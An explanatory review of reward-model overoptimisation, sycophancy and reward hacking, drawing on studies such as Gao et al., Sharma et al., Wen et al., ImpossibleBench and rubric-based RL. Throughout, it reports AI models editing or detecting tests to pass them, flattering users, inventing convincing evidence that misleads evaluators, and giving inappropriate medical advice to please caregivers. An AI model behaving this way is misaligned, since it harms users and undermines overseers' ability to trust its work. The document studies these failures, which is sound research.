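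Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-n, measured by KL divergence, for the same improvement. Some changes, such as a different turn of phrase, can add to the KL divergence without affecting either score, so the same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization pressure in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the methods looked much more alike. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later found a similar difference, with best-of-n coming close to the highest reward any method could achieve at a given KL divergence and reinforcement learning falling well short. They measured how efficiently each method raised the reward model's own score, which may or may not improve the answers.

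Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to give points for length, and it will keep doing so even when answers are so long that extra length no longer helps. Normally distributed errors that are independent of the goal cannot explain the downturn, because with them a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold score.

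In the team's comparison of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one did not appear to find such weaknesses sooner. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher gold score. The comparison covered only two sizes, both small by present standards, so it is weak evidence about highly capable systems. Gao and colleagues expected that their curves might not hold for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

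### What a synthetic gold score cannot show

Gao and colleagues print the answers that one small proxy picked for a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water?

| Answers drawn | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At 100 answers, the proxy has replaced the right answer with a bad one, and the gold score drops. But the gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, which shows that the gold score is itself only a proxy for what people want. A single riddle is weak evidence about averages over many questions, which followed a far cleaner trend.

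The experiment measures how a reward model departs from its labels but not how the labels depart from what people want, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation. They also warn that reward models may share errors. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate a confident tone, that tone counts as quality in the experiment. Stiennon and colleagues' result with human judges suggests that the downturn is real, but it doesn't show where the peak lies for human preferences in general.

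### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some newer methods train the policy on people's choices directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It relies on the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The same equation can be solved for the score a trained policy implies for an answer, which is λ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant shared by every answer to the request. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so a developer can put these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy until the formula predicts people's choices.

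Overoptimisation can occur even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. For all three methods, the trained model's win rate rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

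The formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning described these results well, but a parabola in d did about equally well, so the study supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact shape. Because DPO tends to produce ever longer answers, Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length, but overoptimisation persisted. The training statistics were not a reliable warning either. Under DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of a policy's implied scores in predicting the preferred answer was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries. A developer who wants to stop at the peak would therefore have to judge the summaries separately.

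### How much pressure a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data helped beyond that point, but they found no simple formula for how much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a newer gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they increased n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score.

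They also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request, so it represents how far the comparisons carry over to new requests.

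The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit. Only more comparisons can, and they raise it very slowly. Doubling the limit requires quadrupling the logarithm, so if 1 + 2pM starts at 1,000, then 1 + 2pM has to grow to a trillion.

In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, even when simulated disagreement among judges reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain there than its slowness. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy. The law would imply that developers should increase the permitted KL divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It doesn't give them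 a specific limit, because p is hard to know for a real model.

### What the usual remedies leave

The most common remedy for overoptimisation is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. This was much like ending training early, although they caution that the result may depend on the training settings. A penalty can therefore prevent overoptimisation if the developer knows roughly where the gold score peaks, but it doesn't raise that peak.

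The exact solution used in DPO shows why weak penalties are risky. If the reward model overrates an answer by e points, the error multiplies that answer's probability, relative to a correctly scored answer, by exp(e/λ), where λ is the penalty weight. An error of half a point multiplies it by 1.6 when λ is 1, and by 148 when λ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of quality depends on this exponential factor. Raising λ shrinks the effect of both errors and real differences in quality, because both enter the formula through the same score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, even a small KL divergence does not guarantee a useful policy.

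Some developers limit how long they train on preferences. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that the last reinforcement-learning stage for its reasoning model took 1,700 steps, and that it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. For mathematics and code, it checked answers by rule instead of using learned reward models. The preferences came from another model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared pairs of answers in place of human judges. The company also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

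Another remedy is to combine several reward models in an ensemble, in the hope that if one scores a bad answer too highly, the others will not. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this at Google with human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random starting values and samples of text, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores for a policy's answers diverged more and more as the policy trained against one of them.

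Averaging the scores of several reward models helped, especially when the models had been trained separately from the start. Eisenstein and colleagues selected Reddit summaries with single reward models and with ensembles, then used a larger reward model to compare them with the original policy's summaries. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3 per cent of the time. The win rate was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble of five models that shared their initial training and 90 per cent for an ensemble of five with separate initial training.

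But the ensembles did not catch errors that all their members made. When the team trained an assistant to be helpful, lists rose to about half of its answers, although they made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Models trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. If five reward models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging their scores reduces this to 0.45, but if all five overrate lists by half a point, so does the average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that its members' common reward signal would produce, including any bias they share.

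*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same failure in a setting where the correct answers are known. A model trained on school mathematics problems, and a group of AI evaluators supplied its reward. The group gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator did. Accuracy improved at first, but late in training it fell while the reward kept rising.

Larger reward models help more directly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell steadily as the proxy grew, although the peak remained. If α stays the same, halving β doubles both the distance to the best-of-n peak and the gain there. Eisenstein and colleagues found that larger reward models, like smaller ones, scored their own top choices much higher than separately trained reward models did.

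Developers can also keep the reward model's data current by collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retraining the model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay constant, its final gold score is β · d · log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to three adds another 0.41βd. They expected this formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a simulated gold standard. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

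Ensembles, larger reward models and new human comparisons are all ways to predict people's choices more accurately. If tenants pick a draft that wrongly calls a rent rise illegal, a more accurate reward model will give that draft a higher score.

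## Human approval as a flawed measure

People can approve of a wrong answer, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would be only a proxy for correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves of it, and how highly it is scored by a reward model trained on human approval.

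People who judge answers quickly have to rely on visible signs of quality. Wen and colleagues review earlier research which found that such judges overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. These signs are often reasonable guides, since someone who knows a subject can usually write about it confidently and at length. But a model trained for approval can learn to write that way without knowing the subject.

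### Sycophancy in assistants and in preference data

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants for it: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. They asked each assistant to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. Comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

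In another test, the user responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, and Llama 2 had the largest drop. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly.

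To find out whether people's choices encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula to the human choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. αᵢ is the weight of that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

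Even a bias of this size can matter once training amplifies it. If a flattering draft beats an equally good plain one 56 per cent of the time, it scores 0.24 points higher. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training then multiplies the flattering draft's probability relative to the plain one by 11.

Real training had less uniform effects. Using the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 responses made an assistant less likely to adopt users' wrong answers. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased towards what users liked.

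Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored them lower 45 per cent of the time. Human judges also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The judges had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so a wish for agreement can't explain their errors. They had no internet access, and some of the false answers convinced them.

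### Evaluators who became worse at spotting errors

If a well-written falsehood can convince people, training for approval might make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen and colleagues tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

They trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. For the programming model, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. This reward tracked people's verdicts almost as closely as one person's verdicts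 tracked another's.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
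|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Someone guessing between the two possible answers would be wrong half the time, so the readers in the top row ended up doing worse than chance.

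The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the answers improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. However, the models were small by present standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

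### Current models and where sycophancy comes from

People still seem to like accurate assistants less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured how often it stayed accurate when a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. It scored 81.9 per cent when told to put accuracy first, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, and 8.7 per cent when told to put agreement first. About 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly agreeable one, to discuss policy questions or improve emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They did not rate the two agreeable versions significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

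These ratings therefore could not distinguish an assistant that holds out more than half the time from one that almost always gives in. But people gave the ratings after tasks with few clear right answers, so they had little chance to notice inaccuracy or be harmed by it. The quality of their finished emails also did not differ significantly between versions of the assistant.

Agreement is often the right response, which complicates the case against using preferences as a measure. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore counted agreement as a failure only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. In three large sets of human choices, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest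 where agreement was appropriate.

The exceptions depended on who was choosing. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. People from five countries, whose choices were collected in a dataset designed to capture diverse values, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models with invented users. Giving a model a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

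Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers teach a model to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, each model already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later rise came after preference training, when developers rewarded OLMo 3 for answers that a program could check. Its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent during that stage.

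This is good evidence against blaming preference training alone, but human approval could still be a cause. People or existing models write the example answers, and someone decides which are good enough to include. If those people like agreeable answers, their approval has shaped the model before anyone compares two drafts. Sharma and colleagues had already found sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning, and argued that the training should have removed it if the reward model strongly penalised it.

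### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining many reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

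A made-up calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and users' thumbs-up ratings add 1.5. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the answer loses 0.5 points overall. If the two signals have equal weight, it gains 0.25 points, even though neither signal has changed.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions. A small group of users also tried it in an A/B test, a comparison with the old model, and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call".

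The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people use the model. The company was therefore checking the update partly with the same measure it had just started training on. If the model had learned to win thumbs-up ratings by flattery, the test would have counted that as an improvement.

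The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its initial explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

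The company then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI wrote both accounts and didn't say in either how much each change contributed. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but it's still a form of approval, and it can't reflect harm that the user never discovers or never connects with the advice.

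### Leaderboards built on votes

Companies also compete for approval in public. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents, so the site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and rescales the results. On the customary scale, a model with rating R_A beats one with rating R_B with probability

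P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64 per cent of the time, and a model with a 10-point lead is expected to win 51.4 per cent. The calculation assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails. Its analysis of about two million comparisons found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before publishing a score for only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. As with the ten versions of the tenant's assistant, picking the top scorer selects partly for luck.

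To test this, they secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It added that any company may test as many versions as the system can handle. Singh and colleagues had used simulations to estimate the advantage at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena disputed these figures because they depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated the advantage at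 about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

Arena promised that if more than ten versions had been in testing at once, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. In an earlier reply, it had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this policy doesn't address the problem, because a company can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score.

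New votes can correct for luck, but not for a difference between what voters like and what serves them. Arena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. This is true if the best model is the one that Arena's voters prefer. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on data from the site raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to live votes. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Arena runs the site and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to it.

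### When the person asking is not the patient

Leaderboard voters judge answers to their own questions, but the person asking a medical question is often a parent, an adult child or a pet owner, and the advice affects someone else. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces CareDistance, a benchmark for studying this situation. Its 450 cases are based on clinical guidance and divided equally between older people, children and animals.

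The researchers kept the medical facts of each case fixed and varied what the caregiver wanted and how they expressed it. One AI system played the caregiver for up to five exchanges, and another judged whether the advice had become inappropriate. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's advice became inappropriate, counting only those where it was appropriate when the caregiver first asked neutrally.

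| Model | Caregiver states no preference | Caregiver wants a worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Long conversations alone cause some of these failures, since Kimi K2.5 often failed even when the caregiver stated no preference. But a stated preference made every model do worse. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's spit-up while explaining why it objected. When caregivers who wanted the worse option also stressed practical difficulties, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose to 65.2 per cent. The judge rated the potential harm as moderate or severe in at least 78 per cent of each model's failures when the caregiver had stated a preference.

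The exact percentages are uncertain. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations and also found more failures when the caregiver wanted a worse option. But they found increases of 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, while the AI judge found an increase of 46.7 on the same conversations. Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. CareDistance did not test the older model, so both findings could be right.

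Caregivers' preferences didn't sway the models more than patients' did. In 112 cases where an older patient could plausibly have asked for advice in person, failures rose by 35.4 points when the preference came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from an adult child, a difference well within the margin of error. When a caregiver wanted the worse option, a question about what the patient wanted, or a suggestion to find out, appeared in only 12.6 per cent of answers that gave inappropriate advice and 17.5 per cent of final answers where the advice had stayed appropriate.

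CareDistance didn't collect approval ratings, but a parent who has asked for a medicine five times would presumably rate an answer that agrees higher than one that refuses. A patient who asks on their own behalf may later feel the effects of bad advice and rate it accordingly. A baby or a dog can't rate anything, so a score based on users' approval would leave out how the advice affected them, even if every user answered honestly. In the children's cases, instructing the models to put the patient's care first reduced failures, for example from 56.7 to 42.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 with the most insistent kinds of caregiver, but many remained.

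### Whether preferences are evidence of values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic problem with human approval than misinformation or asking the wrong person. It rejects the view that an AI system is aligned with people when it satisfies their preferences as fully as possible. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a record of choices leaves out the reasons. A tenant might pick a polite draft because she values courtesy or because she is afraid of her landlord. The data would look the same in both cases, but she would need different help.

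Using a single score also assumes that people can rank any two options. Suppose the tenant can't decide between a friendly letter that protects her relationship with the landlord and a firm one that defends her rights. If the two letters had equal scores, any improvement to the firm one, such as correcting a date, would put it ahead. Yet she may still be unable to decide after the correction, and no assignment of scores can represent her indecision both before and after it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that leave some options unranked.

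There is also a problem with inferring what people want from what they choose. Researchers commonly assume that the probability of choosing option c is proportional to

exp(β · U(c))

where U(c) is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably they choose what they value. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. But reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, so the same choices fit a person who usually picks what she values and one who usually picks what she doesn't. Nobody believes the second description, but the choices alone can't rule it out. Less extreme versions of the problem are harder to dismiss. When a tenant picks the draft that calls the rent rise illegal, she may value reassurance above accuracy, or she may value accuracy and be mistaken about the law.

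*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) connects this to an older distinction between the preferences people reveal through their choices and those they would have if they were rational and informed. It also notes that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. A tenant who has lived with damp for ten years may no longer think of asking for repairs.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone affected agree on them. They accept that learning a score from preferences can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against one another.

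The best defence of preferences is that they are fairly good evidence about the goal, even if they are not the goal itself. The people whose choices Sharma and colleagues studied favoured truthful answers as well as agreeable ones, and OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong. An evaluator who ignores the tenant's choices also misses what she knows about her own situation, and risks replacing her values with their own.

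In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers also came from human judgement, by panels of three to five people with no time limit. The evaluators who were misled had three minutes and read an argument from a model trained to win them over. The comparison suggests that human judgement can be reliable when people have enough time and information, although a model trained on a careful panel's verdicts might mislead even that panel.

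The defence is weaker when people other than the user bear the consequences, or when the advice a user is judging shapes what that user wants. Role-based standards could help, since a good paediatric adviser has duties to the child whatever the parent prefers. But people would still have to agree on those duties, put them into words, and decide whether a particular answer had fulfilled them.

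## Rules, tests and checklists as the measure

Rule-based evaluation doesn't depend on whether a reader likes an answer, but somebody has to write the rules. A program, model or person, which researchers call the verifier, then has to decide whether the answer meets them. The score can be misleading if the verifier credits an answer that breaks the rules, or if an answer follows the rules but is still bad.

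Rules range from exact checks to broad principles:

| Form | Who writes it | Who decides | Where the gap opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check, such as a software test | A programmer | A program | Cases the check doesn't cover |
| Rubric, a list of weighted criteria | Experts or a model | Usually a model | Lenient marking and missing criteria |
| Written principles, such as a constitution | The developer | A model or a person | What broad words mean in a particular case |

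A program can count the pages of the tenant's letter, but a model would have to judge whether the letter explains why the clause it cites is relevant. A principle such as "serve the user's interests" covers her approaching deadline even if nobody thought to list it, though it leaves far more to the judgment of whoever applies the principle.

### Passing software tests without doing the task

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers like to reward coding models for passing tests because the verdict is quick and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The goal is a program that works on every input, but the tests cover only some of them.

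In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written description of the task, and told the models to follow the description. A model could pass only by gaming the tests. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of impossible tasks from real software projects and 54 per cent of another, but only 2.9 per cent of a set of short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised them. Hiding the tests cut gaming almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

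Newer models still do this. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5 per cent of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20 per cent when told not to. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same standard setup. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working hours, before a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

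A program can also pass its tests and still be bad even if the model that wrote it wasn't gaming them. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding models build 30 programs of very different sizes. The models could see tests of each feature separately, but not a second set of tests that used the features together. Nearly all the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests and did worse on the hidden ones. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size.

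Stronger models had smaller gaps in this study, but in *ImpossibleBench* more capable models generally gamed more. The most likely reason is that the hidden tests also measure ability. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming, and a weak model may be unable to make the parts of a large program work together.

METR also asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed an automated test. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some of the rejected code didn't solve the problem, and some was merely badly written. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular change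 may also reject other correct solutions.

Better tests do help. *GameLogicBench* (2026) checked its own tests against deliberately broken programs and found that, without this step, some incorrect submissions passed. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, models tried to game the tests in at least one run on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but none of these attempts earned any reward.

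### Turning a rubric into a reward

Most requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, a rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer, and a language model marks each one as met or not met. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Training can require rubrics for many thousands of requests, so developers also have models write them.

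The most detailed study of what happens when a model trains on such scores comes from the company Scale AI. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward for an answer as

R = (Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers features the answer should have, which have positive weights, and the second covers features it should avoid, which have negative weights. The result lies between 0 and 1.

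Suppose a man who takes ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and that, with ramipril, it can harm the kidneys | 4 |
| Tells him to get medical help if he starts passing much less urine | 2 |
| States that the risk is higher if he also takes a diuretic (a "water tablet") | 2 |
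| Contains a false medical statement | −2 |

The model replies that ibuprofen can raise his blood pressure, that other medicines can matter too, and that he should keep an eye on how he feels. A strict verifier gives credit only for making no false statements, so the reward is 2/10, or 0.2. A lenient verifier might count the other three criteria as met and award 1.0.

The lenient verifier would have made three different mistakes. It would have accepted half of a two-part criterion, since the reply mentions blood pressure but omits the kidneys. It would have treated "keep an eye on how you feel" as implying urine and medical help, and given credit for something the man was never told. It would also have accepted "other medicines can matter", which is on the right topic but doesn't make the claim about diuretics that the criterion requires.

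Mahmoud and colleagues found all three mistakes when they had a model classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. Partly met criteria made up 36 per cent of the cases, implied content 35 per cent and loose matching 29 per cent. These shares hardly changed during training and were similar in medicine and science, and for good and bad verifiers.

### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

To measure how much such mistakes matter, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical requests and, separately, on about 19,800 science requests. In each subject they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

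Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the verifier had just begun to give credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

N is 1 if the verifier credits a criterion that it did not credit at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three judges mark the answer as failing that criterion. A case is not counted if even one judge disagrees, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

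| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10 per cent of all the medical criteria it marked. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a modest error rate can become so harmful. When a verifier marks a fixed set of answers, its mistakes add noise to the scores, but during training the model earns reward for exploiting any mistake the verifier makes consistently.

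Part of the rise with the weak verifier could have a benign cause. Once a model has learned to meet the criteria it can honestly meet, genuine gains become rare, so errors make up a larger share of the new credit even if their number hasn't grown. But the answers also got worse. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 while the weak verifier's score kept rising.

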